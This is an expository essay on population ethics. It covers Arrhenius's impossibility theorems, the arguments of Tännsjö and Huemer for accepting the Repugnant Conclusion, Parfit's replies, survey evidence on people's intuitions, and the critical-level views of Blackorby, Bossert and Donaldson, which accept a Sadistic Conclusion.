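# Accepting the Repugnant or the Sadistic Conclusion in response to Arrhenius's impossibility theorems

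## What the impossibility theorems show and which conditions can be given up

Population ethics concerns choices about how many people will exist and how well they will live. Its central tool is the population axiology, which ranks possible populations, including those of different sizes, as better, worse or equally good. Derek Parfit set most of the field's problems in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Gustaf Arrhenius later proved that no axiology can satisfy certain short lists of requirements, called adequacy conditions, even though most people would accept each one at first sight. At least one condition on each list must therefore be rejected, and some writers have chosen one and defended the unwelcome result. Torbjörn Tännsjö and Michael Huemer accept what Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion. The economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson accept a version of what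 Arrhenius named the Sadistic Conclusion.

### Welfare levels and the three conclusions

A welfare level is a number that represents how well a person's whole life goes for that person. Zero is the neutral level, where a life is neither worth living nor worth avoiding for the person living it. The usual comparison is between population A, say a million people at level 100, and population Z, a vast number of people at level 1, whose lives are barely worth living. Parfit described a life in Z as one of potatoes and Muzak, or as one with just enough ecstasy to outweigh the agony.

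Total utilitarianism ranks populations by their total welfare. In *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*, Sakamoto (2025) gives an example in which ten people at welfare level 10 have a total of 100 and 101 people at level 1 have a total of 101, so a total utilitarian must prefer the second group. The same reasoning leads to the Repugnant Conclusion that, for any population of very good lives, some larger population of lives barely worth living would be better. The Very Repugnant Conclusion is the same claim, except that the larger population also contains many terrible lives.

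Ranking populations by average welfare avoids all this and runs into something else. Take Sakamoto's ten people at level 10 again. Adding a hundred people at level 1 pulls the average down to about 1.8, while adding one person at level −1 pulls it down only to 9. On the average view it is better to add the one person whose life is worth avoiding. This is the Sadistic Conclusion: it can be better to add people with negative welfare than to add a larger number with positive welfare, when nobody else's welfare changes. (Arrhenius's own definition leaves out "larger", but on the views that matter most here the happy group is always the bigger one.)

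### From level 100 to level 1 in small steps

The simplest of Arrhenius's six theorems needs only two conditions, which Teruji Thomas states in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*. Under Quantity, for any population at one positive welfare level, a large enough population one level lower is at least as good. Under Egalitarian Dominance, if two populations have the same size and everyone within each is equally well off, the one at the higher level is better. The levels are very close together, and Thomas suggests a gap about as big as the benefit of eating one gram of chocolate.

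Suppose population A has a million people at level 100. By Quantity, some larger population at level 99 is at least as good as A, some still larger population at level 98 is at least as good as that one, and so on. After 99 applications, everyone is at level 1. Because "at least as good as" is transitive, this last population is at least as good as A. By Egalitarian Dominance, a population of the same size with everyone at level 2 is strictly better than the one at level 1, and therefore strictly better than A, as the Repugnant Conclusion states.

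The exchange rate does not affect the conclusion. For a total utilitarian, the population has to grow by a factor of exactly 100 over all the steps. If someone instead requires it to double at every step, it ends up 2⁹⁹ times as large, or about 6 × 10²⁹ times. This number is huge but finite, and the Repugnant Conclusion sets no limit on the size of Z.

Quantity is easy to accept for a drop in welfare from 100 to 99. It is still the obvious condition to reject, since anyone repelled by Z can hold that, at some point down the scale, extra people stop making up for a lower quality of life. Arrhenius's other theorems do not assume Quantity.

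### The theorem of 2000

Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, showed that any ranking of populations based only on people's welfare implies the Repugnant Conclusion, the Sadistic Conclusion or an Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion if it meets three conditions. On the Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion, a perfectly equal population can be worse than an unequal one of the same size with lower average welfare. The first condition, the Dominance Principle, makes one population better than another of the same size if everyone in the first is better off than anyone in the second. Under the second, the Addition Principle, if it is bad to add some people who are all worse off than those already there, it is at least as bad to add a greater number who are worse off still. The third, Minimal Non-Extreme Priority, limits how much one bad life can count. Under this condition, adding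 enough people with very good lives, plus one person whose welfare is slightly below zero, is at least as good as adding the same number of people with lives barely worth living.

To see why, suppose that a ranking avoids all three conclusions. Because it avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, some population of excellent lives, A, is at least as good as any number of barely good lives. Add to A a big crowd at level 3, large enough to bring the average below 4. A population the same size as this mixture, with everyone at level 4, is at least as good as the mixture. A is at least as good as that equal population, so adding the big crowd does not improve A. Adding a small crowd at level 4 is therefore at least as good as adding the big one at level 3. If the small crowd does not make A worse, this follows directly. If it does, then by the Addition Principle the big crowd makes A worse by at least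 as much.

Next, we replace the small crowd with excellent lives plus one life just below zero, which Minimal Non-Extreme Priority permits. We then replace that one bad life with a vast number of lives at level 1, which is no worse if the ranking avoids sadism, and level everyone to 2, which is no worse if it avoids anti-egalitarianism. The final population is therefore at least as good as A plus the big crowd at level 3. But the two populations are the same size and everyone in the second is better off, so the second is better by Dominance, and the ranking is inconsistent.

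Known theories violate different conditions. Total utilitarianism implies the Repugnant Conclusion. Yew-Kwang Ng's theory, on which extra people count for less as the population grows, implies the Sadistic Conclusion. On one version of it, if the world holds a single person at welfare level 100, adding two people at level 1 gives a value of about 92 and adding one person at −1 gives about 94, so adding the person with negative welfare is better. Theodore Sider's formula, which gives the most weight to the happiest among people with positive welfare, avoids both conclusions but has an anti-egalitarian one, and Sider declined to endorse it for that reason. Maximin, which ranks populations by their worst-off member, avoids all three conclusions but violates Minimal Non-Extreme Priority, because no number of excellent lives can make up for one life just below zero.

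The proof assumes a complete ranking, so someone could avoid its conclusion by holding that A and Z are incomparable. Arrhenius replied that a theorist who looks only at welfare must give a welfare-based reason for incomparability, and he doubted that a good one exists. The sixth theorem does not need completeness, so this reply now matters less.

### The sixth theorem

A proof that rules out the Repugnant Conclusion from the start has no grip on people who accept it, and by the time Arrhenius reached the sixth theorem several philosophers did, among them J. L. Mackie, R. M. Hare and Tännsjö. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, therefore replaced the ban with a condition called Weak Quality Addition, which is harder to give up. It rules out the Very Repugnant Conclusion and slightly more. No ranking can satisfy these five conditions together:

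- Egalitarian Dominance: if two populations have the same size, one is perfectly equal and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other, then it is better.
- General Non-Extreme Priority: lifting enough people from lives barely worth living to very good lives can make up for a slight loss to one other person, however badly off that person is.
- Non-Elitism: a slight loss to one better-off person is worth accepting if enough worse-off people thereby rise to the level that person falls to.
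- Weak Non-Sadism: some number of lives at some negative level is so bad that adding people with positive welfare, however many, is always at least as good as adding those lives.
- Weak Quality Addition: some number of terrible lives is so bad that, whatever population already exists, adding enough excellent lives is at least as good as adding those terrible lives together with any number of lives barely worth living.

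The wording of the last condition follows Elliott Thornley's *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology (Independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)*. Arrhenius had let the number of terrible lives depend on the existing population, and Thomas found that the proof fails for that version. The repaired condition is slightly stronger but still hard to deny.

Thomas reconstructs the proof as a series of exchanges, starting with some excellent lives and a crowd at level 3. The first exchange lowers part of the crowd to an abominable level and raises a much larger part to excellence. Applying General Non-Extreme Priority repeatedly, one small loss at a time, shows that the result is at least as good as the original population. Weak Non-Sadism then permits replacing the abominable lives with an enormous number of lives at levels 1 and 2. If that number is large enough, repeated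 use of Non-Elitism shows that bringing everyone to level 2 is no worse. Raising everyone to level 3 is then strictly better by Egalitarian Dominance. The original crowd is now back at level 3, but a large number of lives barely worth living have replaced the excellent lives. Another exchange of the first kind turns some of these lives into terrible ones, which violates Weak Quality Addition.

### Which condition each response breaks

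Total utilitarianism meets the first four conditions but violates Weak Quality Addition. Welfare in A sums to 100 million. A second population has a million people at level −100, whose welfare sums to −100 million, and everyone else at level 1. Its total exceeds A's once it has more than 200 million people at level 1. If the terrible lives were worse or more numerous, enough additional people at level 1 would still outweigh them. A total utilitarian who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion must therefore accept the Very Repugnant Conclusion too.

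Arrhenius allows that someone could consistently accept the Repugnant Conclusion but not the Very Repugnant Conclusion, and suggests giving suffering more weight than happiness. But no fixed extra weight is enough to avoid the Very Repugnant Conclusion. If each unit of suffering counts ten times as much, the crowd in the example has to exceed 1.1 billion instead of 200 million. Thomas's version of the fifth theorem rules out more ways of accepting only the milder conclusion. It uses the principle that benign addition, which means adding people with positive welfare while also making everyone who already exists better off, always gives a population at least as good as the original. This principle, Egalitarian Dominance, General Non-Extreme Priority and a broader form of Non-Elitism together imply the Very Repugnant Conclusion, so anyone who accepts only the milder conclusion has to reject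 at least one of the four.

Critical-level views, which Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson defend, subtract a fixed positive amount, the critical level, from each person's welfare before summing. Adding a life above zero but below the critical level therefore makes a population worse. These views satisfy Weak Quality Addition, because adding lives at level 1 never increases a population's value, but they violate Weak Non-Sadism.

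A view can imply the ordinary Sadistic Conclusion and still satisfy that condition, which requires only that *some* amount of suffering be no better to add than any number of positive lives. Critical-level views violate the condition because, on these views, the badness of adding barely good lives grows without limit and eventually exceeds that of any given amount of suffering. Arrhenius had already drawn this consequence in 2000 and called it the Strong Sadistic Conclusion, on which, for any population of people who all have negative welfare, some population of people who all have positive welfare would be worse.

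No critical level avoids both conclusions. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2022) explain in *Revisiting variable-value population principles* that a critical-level view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion only if the level is positive, and the Sadistic Conclusion only if the level is zero, which makes the view total utilitarianism. They prove a similar conflict for a much wider family of theories, given a mild assumption about very large populations.

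### Is the choice forced?

A ranking of populations can avoid both the Repugnant and the Sadistic Conclusion if those are the only conclusions it has to avoid. Sakamoto constructs one that does so and still treats people impartially, favours any change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off, and never counts a transfer of welfare from a better-off to a worse-off person as a loss. It adds together a total that can never rise above a ceiling and a kind of average (the geometric mean) that drops to zero as soon as anyone's welfare is zero or below.

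The second term causes the problem. Adding one neutral life to a population of very happy people makes the average vanish, and no further gain to the happy people can make up for it, because the first term is already close to its upper limit. If we require that some such gain be enough, the impossibility returns. Adding a single life slightly below zero has the same effect, which Minimal Non-Extreme Priority forbids. The example therefore does not refute Arrhenius's theorem of 2000.

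Another response is to deny that "better than" is transitive. Arrhenius answers that the theorems can be restated as claims about what a person ought to choose, without assuming transitivity. The result is a situation where every available action is wrong.

The most serious challenge is to the assumption that finitely many slight differences connect any two welfare levels. All six proofs rely on it, as Erik Carlson (2015) points out in *On Some Impossibility Theorems in Population Ethics*. Roger Crisp's story of Haydn and the oyster, which Thornley retells, shows why one might doubt it. A soul may choose between the composer's life and the life of an oyster with mild, constant pleasure, which can last as long as the soul likes. Each extra day makes the oyster's life a little better, yet many people judge that no number of days makes it as good as Haydn's. Something like love or autonomy could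 close the gap, but adding either may never be a slight change.

Carlson turns this into a ranking by representing each welfare level as a pair of numbers, the first for higher goods and the second for lower ones. The second matters only when the first is tied. The first number is positive for excellent lives, zero for barely good lives, and negative for terrible lives. Carlson then adds up both numbers across people. A slight loss never changes the first number, so raising others to excellence always outweighs it, as General Non-Extreme Priority requires. Terrible lives lower the first total, and no quantity of barely good lives can raise it, so Weak Quality Addition holds as well, as do the other three conditions. Carlson finds it "very implausible" to give up Weak Quality Addition and takes this result as a reason to think nobody has to.

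Whether welfare has such gaps is unsettled. Love, knowledge and autonomy seem to come in degrees, which would restore the chain of slight steps. Carlson suggests in reply that a very good life may need most of the important kinds of good together, so that adding a missing kind is a jump in welfare even if each kind comes in degrees.

Thornley avoids the dispute by using probabilities, which can change in arbitrarily small steps even if welfare cannot. Suppose some number of gains in lower goods for worse-off people can make up for a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ increase in one person's risk of losing autonomy. After 10¹⁰⁰ such exchanges, the loss is certain, and a finite number of gains in lower goods has made up for it. The five conditions therefore conflict again when Non-Elitism and General Non-Extreme Priority are restated in terms of risk.

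Carlson's counterexample still works for populations that are certain to come about, but every actual choice involves some risk. To keep the ranking in risky choices without giving up transitivity, its defender must reject one of the restated conditions. That could mean holding that no gain in lower goods, for any number of people, justifies raising one person's risk by a tiny amount. Thornley estimates that a coin with that chance of heads, flipped a million times every millisecond since the Big Bang, would almost certainly never have landed heads.

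## The case for accepting the Repugnant Conclusion

Torbjörn Tännsjö and Michael Huemer defend the Repugnant Conclusion with similar arguments. Both move from population A to population Z through changes that each look like an improvement, then argue that people's reaction against Z is poor evidence that any step is mistaken.

### From A to Z by improvements

Tännsjö, a philosopher at Stockholm University, used material from Parfit's own book to defend the conclusion in *Why We Ought to Accept the Repugnant Conclusion* (2002). He restated the argument in *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the Repugnant Conclusion* (2020). He imagines making everyone in population A better off and adding many people whose lives are worth living but less good. He then brings both groups to the same level, with the worse-off gaining more than the better-off lose, adds as many people again at a lower level,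 and repeats the process.

Welfare falls quickly in this process. Suppose a million people rise from level 100 to 101, and another million join them at 60. Everyone then moves to 81, so half of them lose 20 and half gain 21, while two million more people arrive at 50. All four million then move to 66. If each later round doubles the population with newcomers at level 1, six more rounds leave 256 million people at level 3. In every round the people who already existed gain on balance, and the newcomers are glad to be alive. An egalitarian may object that each batch of newcomers brings new inequality. Tännsjö replies that the newcomers have nothing to complain of, since they would not otherwise have existed.

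*In Defence of Repugnance* (Huemer 2008) argues for the Repugnant Conclusion in only two steps, from world A to A+ and from A+ to Z. In A, a million people live at welfare level 100. In A+, the same million are at 101, and another 99 million people are at level 1. In Z, all 100 million are at level 3. Total welfare rises from 100 million to 200 million to 300 million, but the argument does not assume that totals matter. It uses three premises.

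A+ is better than A by the Benign Addition Principle, which says that benign addition is always an improvement. Huemer supports this with the Modal Pareto Principle: if everyone who would exist in either of two worlds would prefer the first out of self-interest, the first is better. A+ meets this condition because the original million gain a point each and the other 99 million would rather live at level 1 than not at all. Some philosophers, such as Jan Narveson, doubt that people who exist in only one of the outcomes should count. This doesn't affect the step, because A+ is also better for the million who exist in both. Those who reject the step are average utilitarians (the average falls from 100 to 2), critical-level theorists, and those who think that extra lives count for less as the population grows.

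Non-anti-egalitarianism implies that Z is better than A+. The same people exist in both, and Z has a higher total, a higher average and more equality, so Z could be worse only if equality made things worse. Almost nobody believes that equality is bad in itself, but Sider's formula and Parfit's perfectionism, which gives special importance to the best things in life, conflict with Non-anti-egalitarianism.

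By transitivity, Z is then better than A. Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels reject transitivity. Huemer replies with the familiar point that someone with circular preferences will pay repeatedly to end up where they started. He also gives a neater argument. Suppose there are four unrelated goods, where w is better than x, x than y, y than z, and z than w. Having w and y is then better than having x and z, because w is better than x and y is better than z. But having x and z is also better than having w and y, because x is better than y and z is better than w. Each pair is therefore better than the other, which is impossible.

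Tännsjö keeps transitivity for a different reason. He thinks that one state of affairs is better than another because it contains more value, and that the amounts of value are definite, a view Parfit came to deny.

### Parfit's reply

In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Parfit (2016) accepts the addition step and the transitivity of "better than", but rejects the levelling step. In his version, some people live at level 200 and a million times as many live at level 1. Levelling puts everyone at level 2, where the art, science, deep love and friendship found at level 200 no longer exist. Parfit holds that this loss makes the world worse, even though welfare is greater in total and more equally spread.

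That is a respectable answer to Huemer's single big drop, but, as Parfit saw, it works much less well against Tännsjö's small ones. Suppose there is a group at level 101 and a million times as many people at 95, and everyone moves to 99. The few lose two points each, the many gain four, and the best lives hardly change. To keep such steps from leading to the Repugnant Conclusion, Parfit has to deny that this is an improvement. He calls the two worlds "imprecisely equally good", meaning that neither is better and that slightly improving one need not make it better than the other. He admits that this is not plausible in itself, but accepts it because he finds the Repugnant Conclusion even harder to believe.

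The case then depends on how far we should trust the reaction to Z. Parfit trusts it more than a principle about helping a million people at a small loss to one, while Huemer considers it the weakest of the conflicting beliefs.

### Two arguments that do not need A+

Huemer also tries to show directly that more people can make up for lower welfare. Suppose that a cucumber sandwich and a music video each put a person at level 10 for five minutes, and that neither affects enjoyment of the other. Enjoying them together gives five minutes at level 20. Enjoying them in turn gives ten minutes at level 10, which seems just as good, so longer duration can make up for lower intensity. Huemer then compares two cases. In the first, Sue lives for ten minutes and enjoys one after the other. In the second, Sue lives for five minutes and enjoys one, and then Mary, an exactly similar person, lives for five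 minutes and enjoys the other. Each five-minute stretch seems equally good in both cases, so Huemer concludes that the cases are equally good and that more people can make up for shorter duration. Doubling a population while halving its average welfare is then no loss. Doing this seven times turns a million people at level 100 into 128 million at about 0.8.

The argument assumes that the value of a life, and of a world, is the sum of the values of its parts. Huemer defends that assumption elsewhere, but someone who rejects the Repugnant Conclusion probably rejects it too. The assumption is easiest to accept for sandwiches, which Huemer chose because they do not interact. It is harder to accept for friendships, since one friendship of forty years is not obviously worth the same as forty friendships of one year.

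His other argument is that worthwhile lives are good, more of a good thing is better, and the value of each extra life does not shrink towards nothing. A hundred dollars matters less to a millionaire because it adds less to the millionaire's welfare, but a unit of welfare always adds one unit of welfare. Most people think the thousandth miserable life is as bad as the first. If the value of happy lives levelled off while the badness of unhappy ones kept growing, then adding enough groups of one person at −10 and a million at +10 would make the world bad, even though such a group looks like a good thing to add.

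Parfit agrees with nearly all of this, including that the value of good lives never diminishes and has no upper limit. But he denies that enough barely good lives must outweigh excellent ones. Huemer says that enough specks of dust will outweigh Mount Everest, which is true because dust and mountains can be weighed on the same scale. Parfit thinks that very different kinds of life have no common scale, and we can use Carlson's pairs of numbers to show that such a view can at least be consistent. Huemer's argument therefore refutes theories on which the value of good lives diminishes, but not Parfit's.

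### Can the reaction to Z be trusted?

People who compare A and Z easily start asking which they would rather live in. Huemer points out that this question leaves out population size, and whether population size matters is the point in dispute. Tännsjö proposes including the risk of not existing. If each of the 100 million people in Huemer's Z had an equal chance of being among the million in A, A would offer each of them a 1 per cent chance of a life at level 100, while Z would guarantee them a life at level 3. Critics found these probabilities arbitrary. Tännsjö replied that, even if they are, nobody should settle the matter by asking where they would like to live.

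Large numbers cause another problem, which John Broome had already raised. A million years and a billion years feel much the same when we imagine them, and so do populations of a million and a billion. People are also bad at multiplying small amounts. A sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick would be about 18 million miles thick after fifty folds, but most people would guess less than a hundred feet. Many people say that no number of mild headaches is as bad as one death, yet few of them want a drastically lower speed limit, which would save lives and only make travel less convenient.

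Parfit replied that we may be unable to picture billions of lives, but we understand the belief that *no* number of them would be enough. He is right that this belief requires no picture of any particular number, but that does not settle where the belief came from. Huemer tests it by noting that many people judge no amount of mild pleasure to be as good as fifty years of ecstasy, yet a thousand years of mild pleasure seems better than one second of ecstasy. If the two pleasures differed in kind, the one second of ecstasy should have seemed better too, unless the higher kind of value needs a minimum duration to exist. Parfit could claim such a minimum more easily for love or achievement than for ecstasy.

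Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, asked Americans to choose between 1,000 people at level 100 and various larger, less happy populations. Answers ran from 1 (definitely the smaller population) to 7 (definitely the larger), with 4 meaning equally good. Participants leaned towards 100,000 people at level 90 but against 100,000 people at level 50. Raising that last number to a billion moved the mean answer only from 2.7 to 2.9 among people told to trust their gut, and from 3.3 to 3.6 among people told to think hard. The experiment had no population at level 1, but people who leaned against a billion people at level 50 would presumably also lean against Z.

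The ten-thousandfold increase changed almost nothing, as Huemer would predict. Parfit would predict the same if people really think that no number is enough. Another experiment by the same team is some evidence against a general insensitivity to large numbers. Participants compared populations that differed tenfold in size but not in happiness. As the numbers grew from thousands to billions, their preference for more happy people faded and then reversed, while their preference for fewer unhappy people became stronger. Some participants worried about crowding, although the instructions ruled it out.

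Another result is a bigger problem for opponents of Z. Participants compared a world of 1,000 people at −100 with a world that also contained 1,000 people at −90, and they tended to prefer the second, which has a higher average but far more misery. Hardly any philosopher would defend that judgement, and participants themselves said, when asked in the abstract, that adding unhappy people is bad. If the reaction to Z comes from the same habit of looking at averages, it is weaker evidence. But participants also disagreed with the total view about happy people. They tended to oppose adding 1,000 people at level 10 to 1,000 people at level 100, and thinking hard weakened this tendency without reversing it.

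### What is a life barely worth living like?

Finally, Huemer suspects that people cannot tell a slightly good life from a slightly bad one. A life of uniform mild pleasure sounds dull and meaningless, so someone trying to imagine level 2 may imagine level −1 instead. The surveys partly support him. In the experiment with the billion people at level 50, 159 of 622 recruits misread the zero point of the scale, including 96 who took it to mean extreme unhappiness. But Caviola and colleagues excluded these people from the main analysis, and the rest still preferred the smaller population.

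Tännsjö makes the bolder claim that ordinary lives in rich countries, with their ups and downs, may themselves come to about +1, and that many lives may not be worth living at all. If so, people in Z would live about as well as ordinary people in rich countries do.

Thomas Søbirk Petersen, in *On the Repugnance of the Repugnant Conclusion*, doubts Tännsjö's claim that ordinary lives are only just worth living. Someone who loses an arm, and can no longer play golf or tennis, may be much worse off and still have a life worth living. That would be impossible if their life had been only just above zero before the accident. Tännsjö anticipated this objection, reporting that members of a disabled people's organisation told him their lives were no worse than before once they had adapted. Petersen grants that many people adapt. But he spent a year teaching philosophy at a day centre for people with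 mental illness, and the people he talked to there said their lives were much worse than before they fell ill but still worth living. This evidence is as anecdotal as Tännsjö's, but Petersen needs only some people who don't regain their earlier well-being, whereas Tännsjö's reply fails unless almost everyone does.

Petersen also finds "barely worth living" ambiguous. It could mean that each day is only just good, in which case a long life could add up to a lot, or that the welfare of the whole life adds up to barely more than zero. A life that is blank except for one pleasant moment, which Petersen calls a "beep-life", could fit the second meaning. Welfare levels in the Repugnant Conclusion are those of whole lives, so Z could consist of beep-lives. No privileged life looks like a beep-life, so Tännsjö's comparison at best makes some versions of Z familiar.

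Cowie (2016), in *Does the repugnant conclusion have any probative force?*, thinks both sides claim to know too much. He examines a test from Clark Wolf and Partha Dasgupta, who suggest asking whether it would be all right to create a person, considering only how that person's life would go. Dasgupta concludes that zero welfare lies well above an income of two dollars a day, but Cowie thinks one could reasonably say yes to creating a very poor person with little schooling and a short life expectancy. The test therefore allows life in Z to be either fairly comfortable or wretched. Cowie infers that, because we do not know what life in Z is like, we can learn nothing interesting from the Repugnant Conclusion about which axiology is right.

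This goes too far. Petersen reports that Nils Holtug and Arrhenius think the problem is the gap between A and Z. Arrhenius assumes for the sake of argument that our lives are already Z-lives, and compares a future with vastly more people like us to one with as many people as now, all enormously better off. He thinks the second is obviously better. Petersen disagrees that it is obvious, and says he would not clearly prefer giving his father fifty more years of drug-induced bliss to having a child. People can disagree about this comparison without first agreeing on the income at which life becomes worth living. Cowie does establish that nobody should reject Z because they vividly imagine squalor, or accept it because it might look like Stockholm.

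### Blue whales and lizards

In 2020 Tännsjö added what he calls the principle of unrestricted instantiation. Under this principle, we may rely on the feeling that A is better than Z only if we still have it when we consider every concrete version of the two worlds. If the feeling depends on special details, he says, we are objecting to those details.

Tännsjö then describes an A world of ten billion blue whales. They live for eighty years in perfect conditions, never hungry or worried, and each has 1,000 units of happiness. The Z world holds many billions of ordinary people who spend a third of their lives asleep, a third depressed by grief, anxiety or unrequited love, and a third quite happy. Each ends up at +1. He doubts that anyone will still find it obvious that the whales' world is better.

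Many people probably will not. But the Repugnant Conclusion is a claim about every population of very good lives, so a single A that no Z is better than would make it false. Tännsjö concedes this, but replies that the repugnance is a separate matter because it is tied to the abstract idea that A could never be worse than Z. An opponent doesn't need that idea. Parfit can accept that the whale population is worse than some Z and still hold that a world of flourishing human beings is better than any number of drab lives.

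Parfit's own example is the reverse. He compares many people living the best human lives with a vast number of the earliest sentient animals, whose slight pleasures are like those of lizards basking in the sun. Total utilitarianism ranks the animals higher if there are enough of them. Together, the two cases suggest that Tännsjö is right that much of the reaction is a preference for whichever world contains love, art and understanding. As Huemer observes in a later essay, *In Defense of Repugnance*, the people in Z might have all the best things in life, almost cancelled out by bad ones. Parfit agrees that the conclusion is less repugnant when Z keeps the best things. This doesn't help a total utilitarian with the lizards, however. Tännsjö suggests that anyone who cares about higher pleasures should give them extra weight, but with any finite weight, enough lizards would still outweigh the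 humans.

### The Very Repugnant Conclusion

Huemer's argument from A to Z does not lead to the Very Repugnant Conclusion, since it never adds anyone whose life is bad. Someone could therefore accept his three premises and the Repugnant Conclusion but reject the Very Repugnant one. Huemer himself endorses ranking worlds by total welfare, so he, like Tännsjö, has to accept that a world with a million people at −100 and enough people at level 1 is better than A.

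Tännsjö answers by describing a harmless version. He imagines that the people with terrible lives live much as we do, only slightly worse, and lose one unit of happiness on balance every eighty years. They live for many hundreds of years, so the losses add up, though reaching −100 would take 8,000 years. No one suffers horribly at any moment, and Tännsjö finds this no more repugnant than Z. If we imagine torture instead, he says, we are troubled by the intense suffering at a moment. We can give such suffering extra weight and still hold a total view.

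This is the weakest part of his case. Total utilitarianism gives the same verdict whether the million people at −100 are mildly unlucky for millennia or tortured for decades, and an objector can fairly focus on the torture case. Giving suffering extra weight only raises the number of barely good lives needed to outweigh it.

It is also unclear whether ordinary opinion supports the objector. Caviola and colleagues asked what share of a population must be happy for its existence to be good overall. When the happy people were only mildly happy (about +1) and the rest were in the worst suffering imaginable (−100), the average answer was 82 per cent, whereas a total utilitarian would require more than 99. When happiness and suffering were both extreme, the average answer was 72 per cent, though total utilitarianism requires only a little over half. Participants were far laxer than the theory in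 the first case and stricter in the second, so they were probably not multiplying at all. Huemer can cite this as further evidence that people compound quantities badly, but it does not show that they endorse the trade.

Tännsjö finds it "quite right" that very high pleasures can perhaps balance very severe pains. But lives at level 1 need not contain any pleasures higher than those of potatoes and Muzak, and total utilitarianism still implies that enough such lives would compensate for the torture of a million people.

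## Critical-level views and the case for accepting a Sadistic Conclusion

Barely good lives can make up for torture only if each of them adds value to the world. In 1984 the economists Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson proposed critical-level utilitarianism, which they later defended with Walter Bossert. On this view, an extra life improves the world only if its welfare is above a fixed critical level, so barely good lives don't add value.

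### How the view ranks populations

On a critical-level view, the value of a population is the sum of u − c over everyone who ever lives, where u is a person's welfare and c is the critical level. If c is zero, this is total utilitarianism. Suppose instead that c is 10. Each of the million people at level 100 in population A then contributes 90, which gives A a value of 90 million. Each life at level 1 contributes −9, so no number of them can match A, and the view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion.

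It does imply the Sadistic Conclusion. Adding one person at −10 lowers the sum by 20, while adding 100 people at level 5 lowers it by 500, so it is better to add the person whose life is worth avoiding. Even five people at level 5 would lower the sum by more than 20. The same holds for whole worlds. A million people at −100 have a value of −110 million, but 12.3 million people at level 1 have a value of −110.7 million, which is worse.

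Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2005), in *Population Ethics and the Value of Life*, also allow a generalised form that gives priority to the worse off. It replaces u − c with g(u) − g(c), where g rises with welfare, but less steeply at higher levels. Suppose that each unit of welfare below zero counts double. The million people at −100 now have a value of −210 million, and it takes 23.4 million people at level 1 to do worse. Priority raises the number of barely good lives needed, but a large enough number still ranks as worse than the torment.

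The view blocks Huemer's argument at its first step. A is worth 90 million. In A+, the original million people move up to 101 and contribute 91 million, but the 99 million newcomers at level 1 contribute −891 million, so A+ is worth −800 million. Z, with all 100 million people at level 3, is worth −700 million. Levelling is therefore an improvement, as Huemer says, but benign addition is not. Any critical level above about 1.01 blocks the step from A to A+, but if the level is very low, such as 1.5, Z is still better than A.

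This doesn't mean that people below the critical level would be better off dead, because death lowers a person's welfare but doesn't remove the person from the sum. Blackorby and colleagues take two people at levels 4 and 1 and set c at 2, which gives a value of 1. If killing the second person cut that person's lifetime welfare to 0, the value would fall to 0. If the second person had never existed, the value would have been 2.

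### People whom the choice does not affect

The main argument for accepting a view with these results is existence independence, the requirement that people who are the same in both options make no difference to which option is better. *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson 2001) illustrates it with a case adapted from Parfit. A parent at level 6 has a disabled child who will live at level 0 without extra resources. The parent can either spend the resources on this child, raising the child to level 5, or have a second child, who will live at level 6 while the first stays at 0. The only other person who ever lives is Euclid, who is long dead.

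On the average view, the parent needs to know how Euclid's life went. If he lived at level 4, average welfare is 5 with one child and 4 with two, so helping the first child is better. If he lived at −10, the averages are 1/3 and 1/2, so having the second child is better. It seems absurd for the choice to depend on Euclid's life. Another example is a group of people who settle a distant planet and permanently lose contact with Earth. It would be strange if the right population policy for the colony depended on how many people had stayed behind, and the colonists could never find out that number.

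Existence independence also makes the critical level the same for every population. If adding someone at level 10 leaves one population as good as before, it must do the same for any other, because the people already there are unaffected and so their number and welfare can't matter. Letting the critical level vary with population size brings back the problem of the dead. When Blackorby and colleagues set it at 0 for small populations and 9 for larger ones, discovering that Euclid had a twin reverses the ranking of the parent's options.

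Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson proved a theorem in 1998, and restated it in 2005, about rankings that meet six conditions. The ranking depends only on welfare, is impartial between people, places one outcome above another if someone is better off and nobody is worse off, doesn't change abruptly with tiny changes in welfare, satisfies existence independence, and has a critical level for at least one population. If such a ranking also avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, it must be a critical-level view with c above zero, with or without priority to the worse off. If we instead require that adding a good life is always an improvement and adding a bad one never is, only total utilitarianism and its version with priority remain. Total utilitarians can therefore agree with Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson on all the other conditions and disagree only about whether to give up mere addition or accept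 the Repugnant Conclusion.

Blackorby and colleagues give up mere addition. Their claim that a life at level 5 should count as a loss rests on their conviction that the Repugnant Conclusion is unacceptable, together with existence independence. They also argue that mere addition seems to assume that people who don't exist have interests, since nobody gains by being created at level 5. But nobody loses by being created at −5 either, and they think adding such a person always makes things worse, so this argument can't explain why a life at level 5 should count as a loss.

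### Their defence of the Sadistic Conclusion

Given a mild regularity condition, no principle that ranks populations of the same size by total welfare can avoid both the Repugnant and the Sadistic Conclusion. Bossert and colleagues report this theorem, which comes from Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson's 2005 book and covers a large class of views.

The exception that the three economists seemed to find in 2001 depends on a different definition of the Sadistic Conclusion. Theirs compares whole populations: for any population of people with negative welfare, some larger population of people with positive welfare is worse. A "restricted" critical-level view avoids this. It uses the ordinary critical-level formula when average welfare is above c, ranks populations by their average when it is between zero and c, and ranks them by their total when it is zero or below. Any population in a higher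 band is better than any in a lower one, so a population of people with positive welfare is always better than a population of people with negative welfare. The drawback is that Euclid's welfare again affects what the parent should do. With c at 2, the parent should help the first child if Euclid lived at level 10 and have the second child if he lived at −14.

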